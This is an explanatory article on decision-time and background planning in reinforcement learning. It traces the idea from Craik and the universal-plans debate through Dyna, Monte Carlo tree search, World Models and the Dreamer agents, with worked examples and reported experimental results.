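# Decision-time planning and background planning in learned agents

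## What are the two ways an agent can use a model of its world?

An artificial agent can use a model of its world for background planning or decision-time planning. In background planning, the agent uses the model to practise, improving a stored rule of behaviour that it later follows without simulating anything. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model when it has to choose an action, predicting where the available actions would lead and comparing the results. Both terms belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to behave. Later authors use the definitions from the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018).

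The difference between decision-time planning and background planning is more than a matter of scheduling, because all of an agent's behavior can come from a model even if the agent doesn't consult one when it acts. Whether such an agent plans depends on how we define the terms.

### The basic terms

An agent interacts with its environment one step at a time. At each step it is in some *state*, which Sutton and Barto informally describe as whatever information the agent has about its environment. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero.

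The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and this can mean passing up a reward now for a larger one later. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much a delayed reward counts. A reward that arrives k steps ahead counts for γ^(k−1) times its face value, so the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The discounted sum is the *return*:

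return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

A *policy* is the rule that maps an agent's situation to an action. In Sutton and Barto's definition, the rule may be a simple lookup table or a long computation such as a search, so an agent with a policy may or may not look ahead. A *reactive policy* is one that produces an action without predicting and comparing the outcomes of alternatives.

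A *value function* is an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. Values obey a useful recursion. If an action always leads to the same next state, and the agent chooses well afterwards, then

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state.

An agent can compute such a number each time it needs one, or it can look up a *cached value* when acting, which is a number it computed earlier and stored. The term comes from neuroscience, where Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, use "caching" to mean attaching a single number to an action or situation to summarise its long-run worth. A table can hold these numbers in a small task, but in a large one a neural network approximates the table, with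 its weights replacing the entries.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus on what a *world model* is, what it should predict or how to build one. It proposes that a world model compresses the state transitions of the physical world under a limited computation budget. For an agent that has to choose between actions, it is enough to define a world model as anything that predicts the next state or reward from a state and an action. People may write the model in advance, as with the rules of chess, or the agent may learn it from experience.

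*Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), explains that a model is worth having because it gives the agent *reversible* access to the workings of its environment. The agent can query the model about states in any order, and can return to the same state repeatedly to try a different action each time. In the real environment, an agent that has walked down a corridor has to carry on from wherever the corridor led.

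### A task with two corridors

A small task can show both uses. The agent begins in a start room with two exits. Going left takes it to corridor L, and going forward from there takes it to room A, for a reward of 10. Going right takes it to corridor R, and going forward from there takes it to room B, for a reward of 4. The agent receives the reward as it enters room A or B, and the episode then ends. No other step gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and nothing is random.

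Both rewards are two steps from the start room, so the reward of 10 counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9 there and the reward of 4 counts for 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. From inside a corridor, the reward is one step away and counts in full. The whole task fits into four rows.

| State | Action | What a correct world model predicts | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start room | left | corridor L, reward 0 | 9 |
| Start room | right | corridor R, reward 0 | 3.6 |
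| Corridor L | forward | room A, reward 10 | 10 |
| Corridor R | forward | room B, reward 4 | 4 |

The third column is a complete world model, and the fourth is a complete value function. Neither contains the other. A reader can't tell from the number 9 that corridor L or room A exists, or from the prediction "corridor L, reward 0" that left is a good idea.

Sutton and Barto make a similar contrast with a slightly larger maze. A rat turns left or right twice and ends at one of four boxes, with rewards of 4, 0, 2 and 3. The rat can find the box worth 4 by following stored values, or by running through the possible paths in a model and picking the best.

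### Two agents that both go left

Two agents are in the start room. The *table agent* holds the fourth column. It looks up the two entries for the start room, finds 9 and 3.6, and goes left. In corridor L it takes the only available action. It makes no predictions along the way and may no longer even have a world model.

The *simulating agent* has the third column but no stored values. It queries its model about going left, and the model returns corridor L with no reward. It then queries going forward from corridor L, and the model returns room A with a reward of 10. This simulated sequence of states and actions is called a *rollout*. The agent discounts the second reward by 0.9 and adds it to the first, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same process for the right-hand exit gives 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The agent goes left because 9 is higher. It then discards both numbers, so it will have to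 compute them again if it returns to the start room.

The table agent had to compute the 9 in its memory beforehand. Suppose its entry for going forward from corridor L is already 10. To compute the entry for going left from the start room, it also needs to know that going left leads to corridor L and gives no reward on the way. It can learn this by walking left or by querying a world model. Using the model this way is background planning. The Dyna algorithm, for example, uses both sources of experience. Either way, the agent computes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the same calculation the simulating agent does when it has to choose an action.

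So a simulating agent and a table agent whose entries came from a model can use the same model and multiply the same two numbers, but they differ in when the model runs and what its output changes. For the table agent, the model ran before the choice came up, and its output changed a stored number that will affect every later visit to the start room. For the simulating agent, the model runs after the agent has seen which state it is in, and its output changes only the present choice.

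Other authors make much the same distinction. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) distinguish the methods by their output, with decision-time methods using the model to select actions and background methods using it to update a policy. A diagram in the survey by Moerland and colleagues shows two arrows leaving the planning step, one towards training targets for a policy or value function and the other towards action in the real world.

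*A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2024) shows the difference clearly by writing both kinds of algorithm in one piece of pseudocode. Both learn a value table and a model from real steps. The decision-time version chooses its action by running rollouts from the current state, and updates its table only from real experience. The background version chooses its action directly from the table. It then picks states and actions at random, uses the model to predict what would follow, and updates the table with those predictions too. The rest of the pseudocode is the same for both.

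### What "when" means

Background planning can happen while the agent is interacting with its environment or when it is not. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes background planning agents as often using a model to improve themselves when they are not interacting with the real environment. Alver and Precup describe background planning as running in parallel with that interaction. For example, the table agent could be standing in the start room while it uses its model to simulate a walk down corridor R and adjusts the entry for that corridor. This would still be background planning, since the purpose of the simulation is not to choose the agent's next action.

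Unlike background planning, decision-time planning focuses on the current state. In Sutton and Barto's account, the agent starts planning after it encounters a new state, finishes by selecting a single action, and starts over at the next state.

The two uses also differ in when the agent does its computation. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, an agent that plans in the background does the computation during training and simply reacts when deployed. An agent that plans at decision time does it at every step. In the two-corridor task the extra computation is trivial, since decision-time planning takes four queries to the model and background planning leaves two lookups in a table. But with two exits from every room and twenty rooms in a row, there would be more than a million routes to compare. Sutton and Barto therefore recommend decision-time planning where a fast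 response is not required, as in chess, where a program may have seconds or minutes for each move. Where the agent must respond quickly, they think it generally does better to plan in the background and apply the finished policy.

An agent can use its model in both ways. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, runs a tree search through its learned model at each move. Hamrick and colleagues explain that it uses the results of each search both to choose the move and to provide targets for training its policy. For such a system, it makes more sense to ask which use of the model is responsible for a given choice than to ask which kind of planner the system is.

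### Why "model-based" does not settle the matter

A reader might hope that the familiar labels *model-free* and *model-based* already mark the distinction. They do not, and the two agents show why.

In their survey, Moerland and colleagues reserve "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that use a model and store a solution for the whole task, such as a value function or policy. The term covers a table agent that filled in its table from a model. They classify the simulating agent as "planning over a learned model" because it stores no solution.

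Researchers who study animal behaviour classify the same agents the other way round. Daw and colleagues identify model-free control with reading cached values, and model-based control with building predictions as they are needed by chaining the immediate consequences of actions. By this definition, the simulating agent is model-based, and the table agent chooses in a model-free way, however its table was produced. Sutton and Barto's textbook uses both definitions, one in its chapter on planning algorithms and the other in its chapter on psychology.

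Both usages are legitimate, but one describes how an agent acquired its behaviour and the other describes how it produces that behaviour now, so switching between them causes confusion. It is safest to define a *model-free agent* by its construction, as one that people built and trained without an explicit world model, whatever it may come to represent internally. The word "explicit" matters because a large network might learn to predict the consequences of its actions within its own layers, even though nobody gave it a part for doing so. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for this in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

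### The two questions

At least in this task, watching the two agents doesn't show which one plans. Both go left every time, so their policies are the same mapping from states to actions.

The word "planning" has no fixed meaning. Sutton and Barto apply it to any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. Under this definition, filling in a table from a model counts as planning, even if the process ends long before the agent acts. Bush and colleagues use "planning" and "decision-time planning" interchangeably. For them, the agent itself must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

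The other question is whether it matters that a model helped to fill in the table agent's table. Imagine two copies of this agent. One learned its four numbers by walking the corridors, and the other got them from a world model that its designers have since deleted. Their tables are identical, so the two agents will make the same choices from them. One could conclude that the history makes no difference, but one could also say that the second copy did its planning early and kept the result, like a traveller who works out a route the night before and follows the notes in the morning.

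The Dreamer family of agents trains a policy on trajectories generated by a learned model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the part that chooses actions as something that "amortizes planning into a reactive policy". The phrase could mean that the policy still contains the planning in compressed form, or that the planning is over by the time the agent acts.

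## Where did the distinction come from?

The distinction is much older than its two names, and starts from the idea that thinking is a way of trying out actions mentally. In 1943 the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions, so that it can test several actions on the model and carry out only the best one. In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar inner environment, in which possible behaviours succeed or fail before the body tries any of them. Sutton and Barto list Craik, Dennett and the psychologist Edward Tolman's work on latent learning among the influences on their view of planning.

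Neither proposal specifies when the trying out has to happen. A person can rehearse a difficult conversation in the minute before it begins or a week earlier. Timing became a practical question for robot designers in the 1980s, because the world may change while a robot plans.

### The dispute over universal plans

A classical planning program worked out a sequence of actions leading from one known situation to one goal. The sequence was only good for as long as the world behaved as expected. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, argued that in any moderately complex or unpredictable environment an intelligent system has to respond to changes as they occur. A robot that follows its plan without checking that its actions are having their intended effects does not do this.

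Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed keeping the planner but having it produce a reactive policy, called a universal plan. The planner receives a goal but no starting situation, and works out in advance a suitable reaction to every anticipated situation. Which reactions the robot uses depends on what happens in the environment. In the two-corridor task, a universal plan would have three lines: go left from the start room, go forward from corridor L, and go forward from corridor R.

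Matthew Ginsberg, then at Stanford, thought this could not work for problems of any interesting size. The argument in Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) rests on counting. Suppose a robot has n sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and a basic actions that it can switch on or off. There are 2ⁿ possible situations, and a universal plan assigns one of 2ᵃ combinations of actions to each, so

number of universal plans = (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ).

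Now suppose that the robot stores its plan as a circuit of g logic gates. Each gate is one of 16 types. Each of the 2g gate inputs, and each of the a action outputs, connects to one of g + n signals. This gives

number of circuits with g gates ≤ 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a).

There are far fewer small circuits than possible plans, so most plans need a large circuit. With a single yes-or-no action, setting the expressions for the number of circuits and the number of plans equal gives about 31,000 gates for twenty sensors and about 15 billion for forty. Ginsberg concluded that an agent needs to do some inference at run time, after it observes its situation and before it acts.

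The mathematics is correct but concerns arbitrary plans. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the same reasoning would show vision to be impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image's pixels also needs an exponentially large circuit. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected similar structure in the relationship between perception and action.

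Chapman backed this up with a program called Blockhead. Ginsberg had offered the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 360,000 possible situations, as a hard case for universal plans. Blockhead copied a stack of blocks in a world of 45 blocks, with around 10⁵⁶ configurations, and acted correctly in all of them. It had no world model. Its central system was a circuit of 152 gates that directed a handful of markers around the visual scene and ignored everything unmarked.

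This is a good reply to the counting argument, but it shows less about planning than it might seem to, because stacking blocks takes only a simple procedure. The agent finds the next letter, clears whatever is on top of it, and moves it across. Chapman offered no small circuit for Ginsberg's other example, a chess combination in which a player attacks the queen because of what will follow several moves later.

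Schoppers offered a more modest defence in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), describing universal plans as a way of caching reactions, which shortens the average time needed to choose a response but takes up memory. The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Ginsberg had never denied that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies. The closing reply, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), distinguished pure reactive plans, which cover every situation, from cached ones, which cover only some and mostly store the results of earlier planning.

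That second description closely resembles background planning. Ginsberg also suggested that an agent can improve its cognitive behaviour, but not its noncognitive behaviour, by spending more mental resources. On this view, a cached plan may be fast and sensible, but an agent that can only look up its reactions gains nothing from extra time to think.

### Compiling decisions

Other researchers treated the matter more as an engineering choice than a dispute. In *Execution Architectures and Compilation* (1989), Stuart Russell arranged the knowledge an agent might hold on a scale from fully declarative to fully compiled. Declarative knowledge describes the world and leaves the agent to work out what to do, while compiled knowledge leads to an action more directly. Russell described compilation methods as turning knowledge into a more efficient form that produces approximately the same behaviour.

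Unlike a compiled program, which should do exactly what its source code specifies, a compiled decision rule may lose some of what the original reasoning would have taken into account. In *The Compilation of Decision Models*, Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (1989) analysed this loss for a choice between two actions. They weighed delay at run time against memory use, and gave procedures for choosing which observations to include in a stored mapping from situations to actions. This let a designer optimise how much to work out in advance.

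### Dyna as an answer

Richard Sutton addressed this exchange directly in his Dyna papers of 1990 and 1991, which appeared just after it. In *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990), he related one version of Dyna to universal plans. He proposed letting a learning agent build its own universal plan a little at a time while acting on the unfinished version.

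Sutton compared three arrangements in a diagram. In conventional planning, the planner stands between perception and action, so the agent has to wait for it. In a reactive system, perception leads straight to action and there is no planner. In the third arrangement, which Dyna uses, perception also leads straight to action, but a planner works alongside and compiles its results into the reactions. Sutton (1991), in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, calls Dyna's execution fully reactive, in that "no planning intervenes between perception and action".

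Chapman had dismissed hybrids of a classical planner and a reactive system as combining the worst features of both, because planning took so much computation and reactive systems looked so little ahead. Dyna avoids some of that computation by never searching deeply. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, also from 1990, Sutton describes its planning as a series of shallow searches, typically one step deep, which together reach the same result as a deep conventional search. For example, the table agent's 9 in the two-corridor task reflected a reward two steps away, although the agent computed it from only a one-step prediction and the stored 10.

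In the same paper Sutton calls the policy a plan "in a sense", though one "completely conditioned by current input". A small maze experiment illustrates this. Halfway through its second trip to the goal, an agent that learned only from real steps had learned only one useful reaction, for the last step before the goal. An agent that also took 100 simulated steps for every real one had by then built an extensive policy, which reached almost back to the start by the end of that trip.

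A table of reactions needs memory for every situation, a problem Ginsberg had raised. Sutton (1991), in *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, concedes that when a task is too large for a table, the agent must approximate one with supervised learning methods, whose capabilities "remain a significant limitation of the approach". The guarantee that planning will eventually make every action optimal comes from dynamic programming, the theory of computing the best behaviour from a complete model, and it applies to tables but doesn't carry over directly to neural networks.

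Stored reactions can also go out of date. In another of Sutton's mazes, a barrier closed the short path after 1,000 steps and a longer path opened. Two versions of Dyna found the new route after about 800 further steps, while a third obtained almost no more reward. An agent in that position keeps acting on its old reactions until it has discovered the change, corrected its model and then revised those reactions.

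In both of his 1990 abstracts, Sutton says that Dyna integrates trial-and-error learning with "execution-time planning". He meant planning that goes on during the agent's working life, in small instalments that the agent can interrupt and resume, though a modern reader may take the term to mean decision-time planning. The language of compilation lasted longer. Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995), in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming*, still describe dynamic programming as a proposed basis for "compiling planning results into reactive strategies".

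### Search from the current state

Meanwhile, other researchers kept the planner between perception and action and tried to make it fast enough. The oldest method in this line of work is heuristic search, which examines a tree of possible continuations from the current state and uses an approximate value function to evaluate the states where the tree stops. Sutton and Barto describe the usual form, in which people design the value function by hand and the program discards everything it computed during the search after choosing an action.

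Early single-agent search methods could not commit to a first move until they had found an entire solution, as Korf (1987) observed in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*. Korf proposed looking ahead a limited distance, making a move, and searching again from the resulting state. This allows prompt action but no longer guarantees the best solution. A later variant, Learning Real-Time A*, also stored an improved estimate for each state it searched from and used it if it reached that state again. So a decision-time method was already caching values by 1990, the year Dyna appeared.

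The next step came from backgammon, where players had long judged a position by "rolling it out", or playing it to the end many times with random dice and counting the results. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, trained a value function in advance, then used rollouts on a parallel supercomputer to improve on its estimates for decisions during play. Galperin called the two parts off-line and on-line. Tesauro and Galperin, in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1997), tested the on-line part on starting policies that ranged from random play to TD-Gammon, one of the strongest backgammon programs of its day. For each possible move, their program simulated many games in which the starting policy made all later choices, then played the move with the best average result. This lowered the error rate substantially for every starting policy, in some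 cases by a factor of five or more.

The phrase "policy improvement" in their title comes from dynamic programming, so the two lines of work were closer in theory than in practice. Sutton and Barto compare a rollout to one step of policy iteration, which the first version of Dyna approximated, except that a rollout changes the action only for the current state. The rollout program also discarded this improvement after using it, whereas Dyna would have stored it.

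Papers by Rémi Coulom and by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. It refined rollouts by directing later simulations towards moves that had done well in earlier ones. Sutton and Barto credit it with most of computer Go's improvement from weak amateur play in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015.

Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, brought stored knowledge and fresh search into one design, which they named Dyna-2. It keeps two sets of weights. The *permanent memory* learns from real experience over many games. The *transient memory* learns from simulated games that start at the current position, and the program clears it before each new game. To compare moves, the program adds the two together:

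value of a move = permanent estimate + transient correction.

In the Go program, another function maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Both memories are useful. For example, Go players usually regard a shape called the empty triangle as bad, and the permanent memory can learn this. In a few positions, making the same shape is a good move, and the transient memory can learn that from games simulated from the current position.

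On a small 9×9 board, the permanent memory alone won only 5% of games against GnuGo, a standard benchmark program, after training on 100,000 games of self-play. The transient memory alone did slightly better than UCT, the leading form of Monte Carlo tree search at the time, and both together beat UCT by a significant margin. Despite its name, Dyna-2 does not quite combine the two uses of a model. Its permanent memory learns from games the program has actually played, so the program uses the model only in the search.

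### The two names

The distinction existed by 2008, though not under its current names. In a paper from that year, Silver and two colleagues used "sample-based planning" for any learning from simulated experience, and reserved "sample-based search" for simulations that start from the agent's real state to find the best action there. Their later paper, *Temporal-Difference Search in Computer Go*, uses the term "simulation-based search". Neither paper has a special term for planning that is not about the current state.

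The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, published in 2018, defines *background planning* and *decision-time planning* as a pair in a short section headed "Planning at Decision Time". The sections after it classify heuristic search, rollouts and Monte Carlo tree search as decision-time planning. The historical notes at the end of the chapter credit earlier work for most of its sections but have no entry for the one that defines these terms, which suggests that Sutton and Barto regarded the terms as their own. They had been working on the edition since 2012, so the terms could be a few years older than the book.

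Sutton and Barto say researchers had tended to study the two uses of planning separately, even though the two can blend. Their main examples of background planning are dynamic programming and Dyna, although Sutton had presented Dyna in 1990 as a way to plan at execution time.

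## How does background planning turn a model into a policy?

The simplest complete example of background planning is Dyna-Q, the version of Dyna in Sutton and Barto's textbook. It learns from simulated steps the same way it learns from real ones. In 1990 Sutton described Dyna as a single process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of it.

### Dyna-Q step by step

Dyna-Q keeps two tables. One holds a value Q(s,a) for each action a in each state s. The other is the world model, which holds the reward and next state that the agent last observed after each action it has tried. At every step, the agent does four things:

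1. It looks up the values for its current state s and takes the action a with the highest value, apart from an occasional random action to explore.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s', and updates the value of the action it just took.
3. It writes r and s' into the model.
4. It repeats the following K times: pick a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, get the model's prediction, and update the value of that action as if the prediction had just come true.

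Both the real and the simulated updates use the same formula, which comes from an algorithm called Q-learning:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',b) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. The term r + γ max Q(s',b) is a new estimate of the action's value, and the bracketed term is the difference between this estimate and the stored value. The step size α sets how much of the difference the agent adds to the stored value. With α = 1, the new estimate replaces the stored value, which works well if nothing is random. With a smaller α, the agent averages over many outcomes.

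If K is 0, the model has no effect at all and the agent is an ordinary model-free one.

In one example of the two-corridor task, α = 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and every value starts at 0. The agent happens to go left on its first trip.

| Update | Value of "left" in the start room | Value of "forward" in corridor L |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 0 | 0 |
| Real step into corridor L | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
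| Real step into room A | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated step into corridor L | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 |

The real trip leaves the start room's entry at 0, because corridor L still had a value of 0 when the agent entered it. A model lets the agent learn that going left is worth 9 from a single simulated step, instead of having to walk left a second time.

The agent picks its simulated steps at random, so it might instead simulate going forward from corridor L, which only recomputes the 10. But it has just two actions to pick from at this point, so with K = 5 it has a 97% chance of simulating the useful one at least once.

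Simulation can't make up for missing experience, though. If the agent had gone right first, it would have learned values of 4 and 3.6. Its model would have no entry for going left, so the agent wouldn't learn about the reward of 10 however long it simulated.

Sutton and Barto tested Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 cells and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. All the agents took about 1,700 steps to find the goal the first time. After that, the agent with no simulated updates needed about 25 trips to get close to the best performance. The agent with 5 simulated updates per real step needed about five trips, and the agent with 50 needed about three.

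Planning reduced the amount of real experience needed but not the computation, since the last agent made 51 updates for every real step. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of planning. Sutton and Barto point out that the agent without planning does particularly badly here because its updates carry a reward back only one step at a time. A model-free method that carried rewards back several steps at once would have done better.

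### Which steps to simulate

Choosing simulated steps at random wastes most of the updates. At the start of the second trip through the maze, only the last move before the goal has a positive value. Almost every other simulated step goes from one state with value 0 to another, so its update changes nothing.

*Prioritized sweeping* avoids much of this waste by working backwards from values that have changed. The agent keeps a queue of actions, and the priority of each is the size of the change that an update would make:

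priority = |r + γ max Q(s',b) − Q(s,a)|

The agent updates the action at the front of the queue. It then uses its model to find every action that leads to the updated state, computes their priorities, and adds those with priorities above a small threshold to the queue. In the two-corridor task, reaching room A puts "forward from corridor L" in the queue with priority 10. Updating it puts "left from the start room" in the queue with priority 9. One more update empties the queue, without any wasted updates. Sutton and Barto report that prioritized sweeping often finds the best route through a maze 5 to 10 times faster than choosing updates at random.

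These methods are easiest to follow when values are stored in a table, but *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2012) extended Dyna to values that are weighted sums of features.

The agent can also simulate whole trajectories by following its current policy inside the model. This concentrates the updates on states it is likely to visit. In randomly generated tasks with 1,000 states, Sutton and Barto found that this method produced better policies early but slowed progress later, when the agent kept updating states whose values were already right. The early advantage was larger and lasted longer in tasks with more states, which may help explain why modern systems with enormous numbers of possible states simulate trajectories.

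### How model errors get into the policy

Because Dyna-Q treats predictions as experience, it also stores the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in room B. Simulated updates will raise the value of going right to 18, and the agent will go right. It will then receive a reward of 4 and correct both the model and the values.

An error in the other direction can last much longer. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 3 in room A, the value of going left falls to 2.7. The agent then prefers going right, which it values at 3.6, and will discover the mistake only if it goes left to explore.

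In a maze experiment described by Sutton and Barto, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old route stayed open. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Its model had no path there, so more planning only made the agent less likely to try it. A variant called Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut by adding a bonus to the simulated reward for any action the agent had not tried for a long time.

The models described so far are *forward models*, which predict what follows an action. A *backward model* starts from a state and predicts which state and action came before it. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides argue that mistakes in a backward model should do less damage. A wrong forward prediction changes the value of a real state based on a fictional outcome, while a wrong backward prediction changes the value of a fictional state, which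 the agent may never visit.

They compared the two in a small grid of four connected rooms. The agent learned faster with the backward model, both when moves were reliable and when 20% of them sent it to a random neighbouring cell. When moves were reliable, however, the agent with the backward model ended up slightly worse than one that relearned from stored real steps.

Updating the value of one state in a neural network also changes the values of others, a problem that tables don't have. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states, a single weight w, and a discount factor of 0.99. The value of state 1 is w and the value of state 2 is 2w. Every reward is 0, so the right answer is w = 0.

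In the most extreme case, the agent always starts its simulations in state 1 and the model always predicts state 2. The new estimate for state 1 is then 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If w is positive, this is more than the stored value, so the update raises w, which also raises the value of state 2 and the next estimate for state 1. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and a hundred updates multiply it by more than ten thousand. The agent never makes the updates from state 2 that would bring w back down.

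The same paper proves that this can't happen with linear values like these if the agent uniformly replays real steps from complete episodes. It adds that learning with a model can diverge but often doesn't. It suggests running the model onwards from its own predictions, so that the agent also updates the states it predicts, and using several steps of reward at a time. However, a model's predictions tend to become less realistic the longer it runs. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how such errors accumulate over a rollout and bias the policy that learns from it.

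### Does the agent need a model, or only a memory?

Dyna-Q's model only returns what the agent last observed, and the agent only queries it about actions it has already tried. In a deterministic maze that doesn't change, its simulated steps are therefore copies of real ones. The agent could do just as well by storing its real steps and learning from them again, which is called *experience replay*. So the maze result shows that extra updates help, but it doesn't show that learning from a world model is better than replaying stored experience.

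Van Hasselt and colleagues argue more generally that if an agent queries a perfect model only about situations it has already observed, the updates will be the same as with replay. An imperfect model used in this way should probably do no better.

One experiment compared a replay agent with SimPLe, an agent that learned only from a neural network's predictions, on 26 Atari games. SimPLe had about 100,000 real interactions per game, or two hours of play, and learned from 15.2 million simulated steps. The replay agent was a version of Rainbow DQN, a model-free algorithm, adjusted to learn from less data. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions. By 100,000, its score was roughly 25% higher, even though it had replayed only 3.2 million steps. It did better than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games.

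This is good evidence against having an agent start from real states and learn from a model's predictions as if they were real, but not against models in general. A model can at least try to predict what an untried action would have done, which a replay memory can't. The paper suggests that models would be more useful for working backwards or for choosing actions.

Some researchers define planning as any use of extra computation, without new data, to improve predictions or behaviour. Replay counts as planning under this definition, even though it reuses stored experience instead of predicting new transitions.

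### Training a controller inside a dream

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a neural world model in two quite different ways. Their agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, z. A memory network predicts the next z, and keeps a running internal state, h. A controller then computes the action a from both:

a = W[z h] + b

In a car-racing game, this controller had only 867 parameters, while the other two networks had almost 4.8 million between them. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, enough to count as solving the game. A controller that read only z averaged 632, so the memory network's internal state was very useful. The world model supplied the 867-parameter controller with information but not training experience, which came from the real game.

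For a second game, in which the player has to dodge fireballs, "World Models" trained the controller entirely inside the model and called this learning inside a dream. The controller then survived for about 1,100 time steps in the real game, well above the 750 needed to solve it.

Early versions of the controller learned to exploit the model's mistakes. They moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber dealt with this by raising the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its predictions are.

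| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the 2,100-step limit in the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than a random agent, which averaged 210 steps. A high score inside a model is therefore not enough to show that background planning has worked.

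In both games, the controller acts without simulating anything. The vision network encodes the image, the controller computes an action, and the memory network updates h. Although h contains information about what is likely to happen next, the agent doesn't compare the futures that different actions would lead to. Whether using h counts as planning depends on the definition of planning.

### The Dreamer agents

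The Dreamer family made this kind of training work on many more tasks. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which has a world model, an *actor* network that is the policy, and a *critic* network that is a value function.

Training starts from a state that the agent reached in real experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the process repeats for a fixed number of steps. These predictions are compact lists of numbers rather than images, so the agent can run thousands of rollouts in parallel. It then computes a target for each state in the rollout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the target in a form equivalent to

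target now = reward + γ[(1 − λ) × critic's value of the next state + λ × target at the next state]

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent relies on the rollout rather than on the critic. Suppose an untrained critic gives corridor L a value of 0, and λ is 0.95. A rollout to room A gives a target of 10 in the corridor and 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 in the start room. A one-step update from the start room would have given 0. The reward has reached the start of the rollout in one pass, although the critic hasn't yet learned anything.

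The critic learns to predict these targets, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise them. In the first Dreamer, neural networks make every prediction in the chain, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted outcome and adjust the actor accordingly. On 20 control tasks with image inputs, it averaged 823 points after 5 million steps. The best model-free agent in the comparison averaged 786 after 100 million steps.

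DreamerV2 applied the method to Atari games with a different kind of internal state, as *MuDreamer* (2024) recounts. DreamerV3 followed as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2025. In the preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a special curriculum. Its actor learns by trial and error inside the model, where an imagined action becomes more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted.

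Dreamer 4 does all its learning before the agent acts in the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. They then trained the agent to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy on rollouts inside the model. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, the agent obtained an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and diamonds 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds from recorded data alone. Compared with imitation alone, training inside the model helped most at the hardest stages.

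Researchers still build on this design. For instance, *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) experiments with three Dreamer-based agents whose world models use different kinds of network.

### What still runs when Dreamer acts

Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 picks its actions "without lookahead planning". But part of the world model still has to run, because the actor takes the model's internal state as input rather than the raw image. The equations for DreamerV3 show which parts the agent needs.

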